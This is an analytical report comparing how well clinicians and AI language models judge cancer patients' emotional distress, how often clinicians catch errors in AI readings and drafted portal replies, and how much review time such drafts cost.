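The doctors recognised 242 of the 837 patients who had a problem, a sensitivity of 29%. They correctly cleared 1,238 of the 1,460 patients without one, a specificity of 85%.

Across patients with and without distress, the doctors were right about 1,480 people, or 64%. They would have been right about 1,460 if they had judged every patient to be free of distress.

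The doctors knew that researchers were assessing them and filming the consultations, so they probably did worse on ordinary days. Their sensitivity also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Fallowfield and colleagues add that a form can't replace a psychiatric interview, and that a doctor who dismissed a high score as passing upset may sometimes have been right.

Doctors who had seen the patient before were no better at recognising distress than doctors who hadn't. The earlier contact could have been a single short visit, so a nurse who has known a family for months might still do better. But the finding is a reason not to assume that clinicians reviewing an AI's reading will be more accurate because they know the patient. Consultations lasted 17.7 minutes on average when the doctor recognised a patient's distress and 14.9 minutes when the doctor missed it, although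 recognising the distress may have made the conversation longer.

Newer work also shows errors in the other direction. *Oncologists' perception of depressive symptoms in patients with advanced cancer*, from 2015, compared doctors' ratings with patients' own, symptom by symptom. The doctors overestimated distress in 49% of cases and underestimated suicidal thoughts in 13%. Their ratings correlated with the patients' at 0.29 for depressive symptoms overall and at 0.08 for guilt, which is close to no relationship. Few of these patients felt guilty, which makes a correlation harder to detect. But the oncology nurse wanted to move guilt up the list for the chemotherapy patient, and these figures give little reason for confidence in that kind of correction.

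Fallowfield and colleagues report that many doctors expect specialist nurses to pick up emotional problems, but that there is little evidence that nurses do so effectively.

### How well does AI read real patients?

The best evidence on cancer patients comes from a South Korean study, *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), in which psychiatrists specialising in cancer interviewed 101 patients. The psychiatrists rated 39 items, mostly psychiatric symptoms, from 0 to 3 during the interviews. Three language models then rated the same items from the transcripts.

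The psychiatrists marked 743 of the 3,931 ratings as clinically significant. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs on 637 of those (86% sensitivity) and on 3,046 of the other 3,188 (96% specificity). Sensitivity was 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both had a specificity of 93%.

The model's 86% and the oncologists' 29% were measured under different conditions, so they don't show that a model recognises distress three times as well as a doctor. The Korean psychiatrists had gone through the symptoms with each patient, so the transcripts contained the patients' answers. The British doctors had about 13 minutes for the whole consultation, including discussion of the cancer. The standard for a correct answer also differed. In Korea it was the psychiatrist's rating, so a model that detected something the psychiatrist had missed would have been scored as wrong. A portal message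 is closer to the British consultations in one important respect, because usually nobody has asked the patient how they feel.

When the models and the psychiatrists disagreed, the models rated the symptom as more serious 57% to 70% of the time. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) reports the same tendency on social media posts, where a model's internal estimate of distress was higher than human labels. With cancer patients, some of the higher ratings came from mistaking physical symptoms for psychological ones. Chemotherapy can disrupt sleep and appetite, and a model may mistake that for depression. An oncology nurse should be good at spotting this error.

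The models also missed indirect emotional cues, and these misses accounted for 9% of GPT-4o's disagreements with the psychiatrists and 20% of Gemini's. Another psychiatrist reviewed the disagreements and found 29% to 39% too ambiguous to settle from the transcript, so a second reader of those cases, human or AI, could only have added another opinion.

Other studies also find that indirect distress is hard to judge. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-4o judge which real patients' questions called for an empathetic response. GPT-4o largely agreed with the people where they agreed with each other, but implied distress and hardship in patients' circumstances remained difficult to judge. Randhawa and colleagues suggest that clinicians help calibrate such systems.

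In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), models gave heavy weight to striking phrases. They rated one post as more severe because the writer mentioned an "existential crisis", which community raters considered mild. They also tended to discount distress described in the past tense. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports a more worrying case, in which a simulated user described putting the utilities on automatic payment, writing down passwords and leaving documents in a folder for a niece. Models praised this as responsible planning, but in the scenario the user was preparing for suicide.

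*Analysing Emotional Well-Being in Cancer Patients* (Alemdar and Bozcuk, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a portal message because it used patients' own writing and self-reports. Alemdar and Bozcuk asked 165 Turkish cancer outpatients to write briefly about how they felt and to complete an anxiety and depression questionnaire. Patients whose statements a language model scored as more positive tended to report less anxiety and depression. That is encouraging, but a tendency across 165 people is only weak evidence that the model read any one of them correctly.

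Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may well read text better. No model can recover what a patient didn't write.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Much of what patients don't write is in their voices and faces. Software that turns consultations into text loses gestures, facial expressions, movement and emotional cues, according to a University of Edinburgh review described in Health Tech World's *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital body language cues* (2026). Letting the AI system listen helps a little in controlled tests. In *CBT-Audio*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate distress in recordings of role-played therapy sessions. Adding the sound to the transcript improved the ratings of eight models, but only four improved significantly. The reference answers came from another AI model and were within one point of an expert panel's ratings on 81% of the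 clips the panel checked. The experts agreed only moderately with one another.

Recordings from a real clinic gave much worse results. Yeung, He and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, tested three voice-emotion programs on 65 short recordings of patients and relatives at a hospital in Shenzhen. Trained researchers had listened to the recordings and chosen the correct labels, mainly by majority vote. The two best programs each got 40 right, or 62%. But 38 recordings were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have got 58%.

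One program recognised one of the nine sad speakers and the other two recognised none. No program recognised any of the 12 who sounded afraid, angry or surprised. The best programs were right less often about patients (52%) than about their relatives (71%), apparently because more of the patients' recordings contained the emotions that the programs missed. Some of the programs' apparent errors may come from the answers they were scored against, since the researchers often disagreed about what they had heard (median kappa 0.23).

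Yeung and colleagues think that programs trained on actors are geared to loud, distinct emotions, whereas people who are ill often speak flatly. Such a program may mistake a voice dulled by distress for a calm one. *Emotionally adaptive support* (Schlicher, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar failures. In one study it cites, programs trained only on healthy people did no better than chance on clinical recordings until researchers added some clinical examples to the training data. In another, background noise and echo lowered the share of emotions recognised by up to 20%.

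### Culture, age and gender

A system that reads patients fairly well on average may still read some groups badly. Schlicher and colleagues describe depression-detection programs that performed differently for men and women, and programs trained in one culture that did worse in another. Mandarin uses pitch to tell words apart, so a program trained mainly on other languages can mistake that pitch for emotion. Even the good results from Korea come from a narrow group of patients, of whom 87% were women and 69% had breast cancer.

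Telling a model more about the patient may not help much. When Li and colleagues added the writer's age, gender and race to the prompt, the models' labels changed but came hardly any closer to the writers' own.

Clinicians have the same difficulty, as the strangers in that experiment showed. People who shared the author's age group, gender and race read the posts somewhat better than people who didn't. The difference was small, and the readers weren't clinicians. But it suggests that a reviewer whose background differs from the patient's may make the same cultural errors as the system, so a hospital shouldn't count on that reviewer to correct them.

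### The case for each as the better judge

The best reason to expect the clinician to be more accurate is that they may know things that aren't in the message. A nurse may remember that the patient's mother died of the same cancer, that the marriage is in trouble, or that the patient joked through the last appointment and then cried in the corridor. The Korean psychiatrists could see their patients, while the models had only the words. Srinivasan and colleagues also report that models give too little weight to relationships such as social support, so someone who has met the family should have an advantage there.

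This advantage disappears when the reviewer has never met the patient, as when a colleague covering the inbox sees the same text as the model. Li and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary readers judge emotions in unfamiliar text less accurately than a model does. Clinicians have more practice than ordinary readers, but the oncology studies don't suggest that it helps much.

The best argument for the AI system is that it can process every message in full, including the sentence about the sons, and doesn't tire by the fortieth message of the day. It can also go through a year of old messages in seconds and flag that a patient who used to write long, chatty notes now sends four words, a change few clinicians would have time to notice.

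Whether the AI or the clinician is the better judge therefore depends on where the evidence is. If the patient has stated a feeling in words, a current model will probably find it, and a hurried clinician may not. If the evidence is in the patient's history or manner, only someone who was there can supply it. An override is most trustworthy when the clinician can name the fact behind it ("she told me on Tuesday that she isn't sleeping") and least trustworthy when it rests on a different hunch about the same words. Lowering a rating calls for particular care because the British doctors missed 595 of 837 patients with a probable problem.

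A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to run. Patients could complete a short questionnaire about their feelings when they send a message. A model, a clinician who knows the patient and a clinician who doesn't would then each give a reading without seeing the others'. The difference in accuracy between the two clinicians would show how much knowing the patient helps.

### "I'm fine"

Suppose a patient learns on Monday that their cancer has spread. On Wednesday a nurse messages to ask how things are, and the patient replies, "I'm fine, thanks."

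The patient may be coping, in shock, protecting the nurse, or unwilling to discuss it through a website. A model can take the words at face value and rate distress as unlikely, or it can go by what people usually feel after such news and rate fear as very likely. Either would be a guess, because there is no way to tell from the words alone which is right.

If the doctor who broke the news has an impression of the patient's emotions, it deserves less weight than most people would give it. Ford, Fallowfield and Lewis (1994), in *Can oncologists detect distress in their out-patients*, studied five oncologists in bad-news consultations, and only one gave ratings that consistently matched the patients' own. In the larger British study, 36% of all patients had a probable psychological problem. Among the 1,833 whom the doctors judged not to be distressed, 595 had one, or about 32%, so a doctor's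 sense that a patient is fine changes the odds very little. A doctor's worry is more informative, since 52% of the patients who seemed distressed had a probable problem.

A phone call would add the patient's voice. Hu and colleagues note that "I'm fine" means something different in a flat, withdrawn voice than in a steady one. But a person should do the listening. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested four audio models on artificial speech that combined positive words, such as "I am fine", with a sad voice. The models identified both the sadness and the positive words in 0% to 2% of cases. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) also found that four such models judged emotion mainly from the words. Extra training on mismatched examples improved the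 models that Chen and colleagues tested, so this weakness may not last.

The patient's answer to a better question is the evidence most likely to settle the matter. It is easy to answer "fine" to "How are things?", but harder to brush off "How have you slept since Monday?" or "What has been on your mind most?" A screening questionnaire would also help because it covers specific symptoms, though it measures general distress and won't show what the patient is afraid of.

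Even then, patients may not disclose everything. *How successful are oncologists in identifying patient distress* notes that patients' denial often complicates the doctor's estimate, and denial can affect a questionnaire as easily as a conversation. If the patient's answers, the phone call and the family's account all agree, the nurse can be reasonably confident. If the patient ticks "no more than usual" throughout but a son reports that his parent has stopped eating, the nurse has good reason to keep asking, but not yet to enter "fear: very likely" into the system. Until the nurse knows more, the reply should not tell the patient how frightened they must be or treat "fine" as the end of the conversation.

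## Do clinicians catch errors when they review AI output?

A clinician who judges emotions well may still fail to notice that the AI's reading is wrong. No published study appears to have measured how often clinicians catch these errors. The indirect evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers planted errors in other kinds of AI output, such as draft replies and suggested diagnoses, and counted how many the reviewers corrected. Reviewers usually missed many of the errors, and in some experiments they also introduced errors into correct output.

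### Why reviewers accept wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss or discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in hospitals. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, attributes it to people choosing whatever takes the least mental effort. The paper cites a study in which clinicians accepted heart-tracing software's mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

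Language models may make the problem worse because they write fluently. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. An experiment published in August 2026 comes close to a direct test. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people used an AI tool that identified skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. For people without medical training, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained bad advice convincingly.

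The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. But *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) cites work in which physicians under mental strain were more likely to reject such advice. A hurried clinician might therefore approve a wrong reading or reject a right one.

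Beck and colleagues hired 2,784 people online to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more of the wrong figures when flagging a mistake also required the effort of entering the right figure. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation.

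The participants weren't clinicians, and the right answer was in a table in front of them. Still, the finding is worrying for overrides. The nurse could accept RECAP's ratings for the chemotherapy patient with one click, but overriding them would mean choosing new ratings, waiting for another draft and reading it from the top.

Reviewers also come to trust a system more as it gets things right. A reviewer who has approved thirty good drafts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous, and it usually isn't. So as the system improves, its reviewers become less likely to be paying attention when it fails.

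### Four faulty drafts

The most relevant experiment for patient messages is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed AI drafts for 18 simulated portal messages. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Fourteen of the drafts were sound and four contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

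- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as having a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five dealt with the child's diabetic emergency. Each physician reviewed four faulty drafts and missed two-thirds of them on average. Only one physician corrected all four.

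Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unchanged, but at least 13 missed the error in it. At least four physicians must therefore have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count these physicians as having reviewed the draft carefully.

Of the 20 physicians, 19 called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention tiredness and confirmation bias, which here means assuming that the draft matches what one already thinks.

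These figures come from a simulation with invented patients, and physicians might take more care when a real child is ill. All 20 physicians also worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the blood clot when writing from scratch. Some may not have known the current vaccination advice, which is a knowledge gap rather than automation bias, though the patient would receive the wrong advice either way.

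None of the planted errors concerned the patient's feelings, so the catch rate of one in three is only indirect evidence about emotional readings. It is probably the best figure available for a rough calculation.

### How much of the draft survives review?

Review can also change what a clinician would otherwise have said. The hospital group Mass General Brigham describes a 2024 study, led by its researchers and published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question from the patient. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's answers to the same questions without being told whether a person or a model had written them. In 31% of cases, they thought a human had written GPT-4's answer.

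The oncologists judged 58.3% of the drafts fit to send unedited. They thought 7.1% could put the patient at risk if nobody edited them, and 0.6% could lead to death. The most common reason was that GPT-4 hadn't told the patient urgently enough to seek care, much like the blood clot draft in the portal experiment. If reviewers caught a third of these risky drafts, the rest, between 4% and 5% of all drafts, would still reach patients. This is only a rough estimate because it combines results from two very different experiments.

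The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the answers the oncologists wrote on their own. The researchers think this is partly because the oncologists valued the drafts' educational material, which is reasonable, since doctors often leave out explanations for lack of time. It could also be anchoring, where people stay close to the first answer they see, and the study can't separate the two effects.

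The same could happen with an override. The nurse who raises guilt from 0.75 to 0.95 has approved the other six ratings, but might have written quite a different list after reading only the message.

### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Experiments on diagnosis show more clearly how a wrong suggestion affects clinicians, though they too are indirect evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

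The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the result. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the study also did not compare these readings with the same radiologists' readings without suggestions. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to classify even without the suggestions.

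Doctors can also be misled by what an AI leaves out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that people may stop looking where the AI has marked nothing.

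*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, used written cases instead of images. It tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

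Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

The training didn't fully protect these physicians. It may have helped, but the trial couldn't measure that because it had no untrained group for comparison. A 2026 trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that warnings about accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points, so how a system presents its output also matters.

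The main evidence that clinicians can catch errors comes from the skin experiment. Physicians, who could check the AI's explanation against years of practice, deferred less to wrong advice than medical students did. But even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in a real clinic, checked whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. The trial doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a seriously wrong assessment, which would be hard to test safely on real patients.

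Clinicians may also miss errors in advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was presented as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A nurse might accept "guilt: unlikely" as readily from a colleague's handover note as from an AI system.

### When review makes accuracy worse

A reviewer can catch the AI's errors but can also change output that was right. With enough of these false corrections, review does more harm than good.

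Suppose that an emotional reading is simply right or wrong. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong readings that the reviewer puts right) and *f* the false-correction rate (the share of right readings that the reviewer makes wrong). The readings that are right after review are the right ones that the reviewer left alone, *a*(1 − *f*), plus the wrong ones that the reviewer fixed, (1 − *a*)*c*:

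accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If a system has an accuracy of 0.80, 20 of every 100 readings are wrong. A reviewer who caught one-third of the errors, the rate in the portal experiment, would fix about 7 of them. With a false-correction rate of 0.05, the reviewer would also make 4 of the 80 correct readings wrong, and accuracy would rise to about 0.83. With a rate of 0.10, the reviewer would make 8 wrong, and accuracy would fall to about 0.79. Nobody has measured any of these rates for emotional readings.

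Review helps only if the reviewer fixes more readings than they spoil, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *af*. The false-correction rate *f* must therefore be below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. This limit falls as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct readings to spoil. The table shows this for a catch rate of one-third, again with illustrative numbers.

| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 100 readings | Highest false-correction rate at which review does no harm |
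|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 13.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 6.7 | 0.083 |
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 0.018 |

With an AI accuracy of 0.95, a reviewer who wrongly changes even one right reading in fifty makes the results slightly worse overall.

The mammography experiment is one of the few sources of measured rates for the formula. A radiologist made a false correction by choosing a different category when the suggestion was right, and caught an error by choosing the correct category when the suggestion was wrong. Suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test images, so the supposed AI had an accuracy of 0.70.

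| Radiologists | Catch rate | False-correction rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Moderately experienced | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Very experienced | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On these figures, two of the three groups did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion. The most experienced radiologists did about one percentage point better than if they had. If the system were right 90% of the time, the same rates would give even them an accuracy of only 79%, below the 90% they would get by accepting every suggestion.

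Some of the radiologists' "false corrections" may be ordinary disagreements between neighbouring BI-RADS categories, which leave room for judgement. But emotions leave at least as much room, so clinicians reviewing emotional readings could easily have a high false-correction rate too.

Other research also finds that people reject good advice. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics describes findings that when an AI system alone outperformed people, adding a person to double-check its work lowered performance significantly. One cause the article gives is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency seems to be strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians.

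In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had to write their own prompts, though, so some may never have seen the model's best answer.

The same reviewer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, accepting wrong readings that look plausible and changing right ones that look odd, so the two biases do not necessarily cancel out. A reading of a patient's emotions that contradicts the clinician's impression will look odd whether or not it is right, and clinicians' impressions of distress are often wrong.

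The formula also gives every error equal weight. If a reviewer corrects one reading that missed a patient's despair but spoils two others by changing sadness from "likely" to "neutral", the system's accuracy falls even though the review probably did some good. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for fewer dangerous misses, but it would then need to count those misses separately.

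### A study of psychologists with no psychologists in it

Direct evidence is missing, but *SimClinician* examines how psychologists respond when an AI system assesses a patient's mental health, and whether they accept the assessment, adjust it or put off the decision. The assessments cover depression, on a scale from 0 to 4, and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), from 0 to 2. These are closer to emotional readings than a mammogram is.

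However, Cenacchi and colleagues used a program in place of a real psychologist. They built a screen that shows the AI's assessment with evidence from the patient's voice, words, face and gaze. The program then chose at random among the possible responses, with probabilities that depended on the assessment and on the style of psychologist it was imitating. They ran it 480,000 times on material from 276 recorded interviews.

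Cenacchi and colleagues' main result was that the simulated psychologists accepted 22.9 percentage points more of the AI's assessments when changing an assessment took one extra click. The researchers call the click a guardrail and say that it improves safety.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the program contains a rule that turns an override into an acceptance whenever the override's probability falls below a set threshold. The simulation shows the effect of that rule, not how a psychologist would react to a click. Accepting more assessments is also good only if they are right, and the study measured how often the program accepted the AI's assessments, not how many errors it caught. The system's estimates for PTSD were poorly calibrated even after correction, so accepting more of them seems a doubtful gain.

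Beck and colleagues studied real people, and their results point to the opposite lesson. Extra effort did lead people to accept more suggestions, but some of the additional suggestions they accepted were wrong. Cenacchi and colleagues warn against mistaking their own gains for clinical results, and they recommend small trials with clinicians next. *SimClinician* may help prepare such trials, but it provides no evidence about how psychologists behave.

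### Would an emotional reading be easier to check?

If a draft tells a patient to take 50 milligrams of a drug, the nurse can check the dose against the medication list. No such record exists for a reading like "guilt: likely", so the nurse has no good way to check it other than asking the patient.

This difference probably makes automation bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because a doctor can check a marked spot on an image at a glance, while checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Judging how guilty a stranger feels seems more like checking a diagnosis than checking an image.

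When there is no record to check answers against, people's judgements can shift towards an AI's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as worries about vaccines or housing, either with or without a language model's suggested labels. Those who saw the suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall pattern of labels significantly, and in most comparisons they felt more confident in their answers than those who didn't.

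Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels for transcripts matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they could see its suggestions. Participants in both studies labelled themes and topics, not emotions, but the studies are probably the closest parallels to a clinician reviewing an AI's label such as "guilt: likely".

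People may have moved towards the model's labels because they were better, but nobody can tell without an independent right answer. Similarly, if clinicians left 90% of emotional readings unchanged, a hospital might conclude that the readings were 90% accurate, when the clinicians had merely found nothing to object to. Schroeder and colleagues demonstrated this problem when they graded the model against labels that people had chosen with its help, and its measured performance rose significantly.

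On the other hand, glaring errors should be easier to catch in a short list of ratings than in a polished draft. The physicians in the portal experiment had to read whole paragraphs, and two of the four errors were urgent problems that the draft had missed. With the chemotherapy message, the nurse would compare seven emotion ratings with a few sentences. If the system had rated hope as very likely, the nurse would probably notice that this didn't fit a patient who is scared that this will not get any better.

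It would help less with subtle errors. If a patient feels no guilt, that doesn't strictly disprove a rating of "guilt: likely", because likely things sometimes don't happen. A reviewer can defend almost any rating in the middle of RECAP's scale, and so will seldom have a firm reason to change one. The formula's assumption that a reading is simply right or wrong also fails here, because a reading can be right about fear and wrong about guilt. Researchers would have to score each emotion separately and decide in advance how large a difference counts as an error.

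A short list can also mislead by leaving something out. If the system names anxiety, fear and sadness, the nurse may check those three carefully and never think about guilt, much as the breast-screening readers overlooked cancers the AI hadn't marked.

Finding the real rates would take an experiment with planted errors, like the one on portal messages. Researchers would show clinicians some readings that matched patients' own reports and some that didn't. Most of the readings would have to be right, because clinicians who expect a mistake on every screen will look harder than they would at work. Researchers would also need correct readings to measure how often clinicians wrongly change them.

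## How much time does review take?

Checking the AI system's readings of patients' emotions would add a task for clinicians who already receive a growing number of messages. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits also rose, so messages don't seem to be replacing them.

Nobody seems to have timed clinicians checking an AI system's reading of a patient's emotions. The closest task researchers have timed is reviewing draft replies, so the evidence is indirect. Studies appear to disagree about whether drafts save time, partly because the researchers measured different things. A draft can shorten the writing but lengthen the reading, or get the patient an answer sooner without reducing the clinician's work.

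### Reading and writing

An early study at the University of California San Diego timed reading and writing separately. For *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues recruited 52 primary care physicians in the summer of 2023. They randomly chose 25 to get GPT-4's drafts immediately, and the other 27 got drafts three weeks later. Another 70 physicians, who hadn't volunteered, worked without drafts for comparison. Software logs recorded the reading time, from opening a message to starting a reply, and the reply time, from starting the reply to sending it. The reading time therefore included any time spent reading the draft before starting a reply.

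Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with 21.8% more reading time (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and 17.9% longer replies. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the confidence interval ranged from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so the drafts may not have saved any reply time.

These changes amount to a few seconds per message. The table shows the medians for physicians who got drafts right away and for those who never got them.

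| | Before | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with drafts | 26 s | 31 s | 31 s |
| Reading, no drafts | 21 s | 22 s | 23 s |
| Replying, with drafts | 70 s | 60 s | 65 s |
| Replying, no drafts | 58 s | 56 s | 60 s |

Tai-Seale and colleagues designed the study to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Their figures also include replies for which the physician ignored the draft. Including these replies understates how useful drafts are to physicians who like them, but it is the fairer measure for a hospital, because its physicians also spend time on drafts they don't use.

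One of the study's examples shows that editing effort can go into the medical advice. A patient had written about a sore elbow and a knee that had got better, and the 103-word draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the friendly opening sentence, about being glad that the knee had improved, and wrote a 59-word reply that recommended an examination before any X-ray.

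Current models probably write drafts that need less correction than GPT-4's, but a clinician still has to read each draft to know whether it needs any.

### Drafts that nobody uses

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients they were shown. Better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20% over the study. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply.

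Clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to answer when they used a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a saving of 24 seconds, or about 7%, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Some of the saving may come from clinicians choosing drafts for easier messages, which they would have answered faster anyway.

A rough calculation shows how quickly unused drafts can cancel out the time saved. Suppose that 100 messages arrive, 20 get a reply, and clinicians start from the draft in four of those. The four drafts save 24 seconds each, or 96 seconds in total. Clinicians would lose all of that saving if they glanced at each of the other 96 drafts for one second.

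Other hospitals saw similar rates of use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers live trials, including one where clinicians used 12% of drafts and another where they used 20%. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% later, after nurses had joined, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In their larger set of 35 studies, Guo and colleagues also found low use, editing of nearly every draft, and inconsistent time savings.

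If a system reads the patient's emotions in every incoming message and most messages need no answer, clinicians will spend much of their checking time on readings that don't affect any reply.

### How much editing does a draft need?

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) estimated how much clinicians would edit AI drafts, but they did not time anyone. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians and used nearly all of them to train models. On a few hundred others, a program compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies sentence by sentence and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete to turn each draft into the clinician's reply.

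The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what clinicians' replies usually contain, wrote drafts that included 43% of the content of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of the drafts' content also appeared in that reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a single score and estimate that such drafts would cut editing by 26%.

That estimate comes from 100 partly artificial messages, not from the 146,000 real exchanges. On 300 real messages for which paid clinicians had written careful replies, the three smaller models averaged about 14%, even after training. Privacy rules prevented the use of the commercial models on the real messages.

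Seegmiller and colleagues also tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another, which would have cut editing by only 24%. Competent clinicians evidently write different answers to the same patient, so a small reduction doesn't mean the draft is bad. In practice, clinicians also tend to accept sentences they wouldn't have written. The oncologists who reviewed GPT-4's drafts judged more than half of them fit to send unchanged. The 26% may therefore understate how much typing a draft saves, but it also leaves out the time needed to check the text that stays in.

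Dartmouth's news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, says that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing. The study can't show whether this is true, because no clinician edited a draft for a live patient, and the release leaves actual editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content, and thinks that at 75% they might do better to start from scratch.

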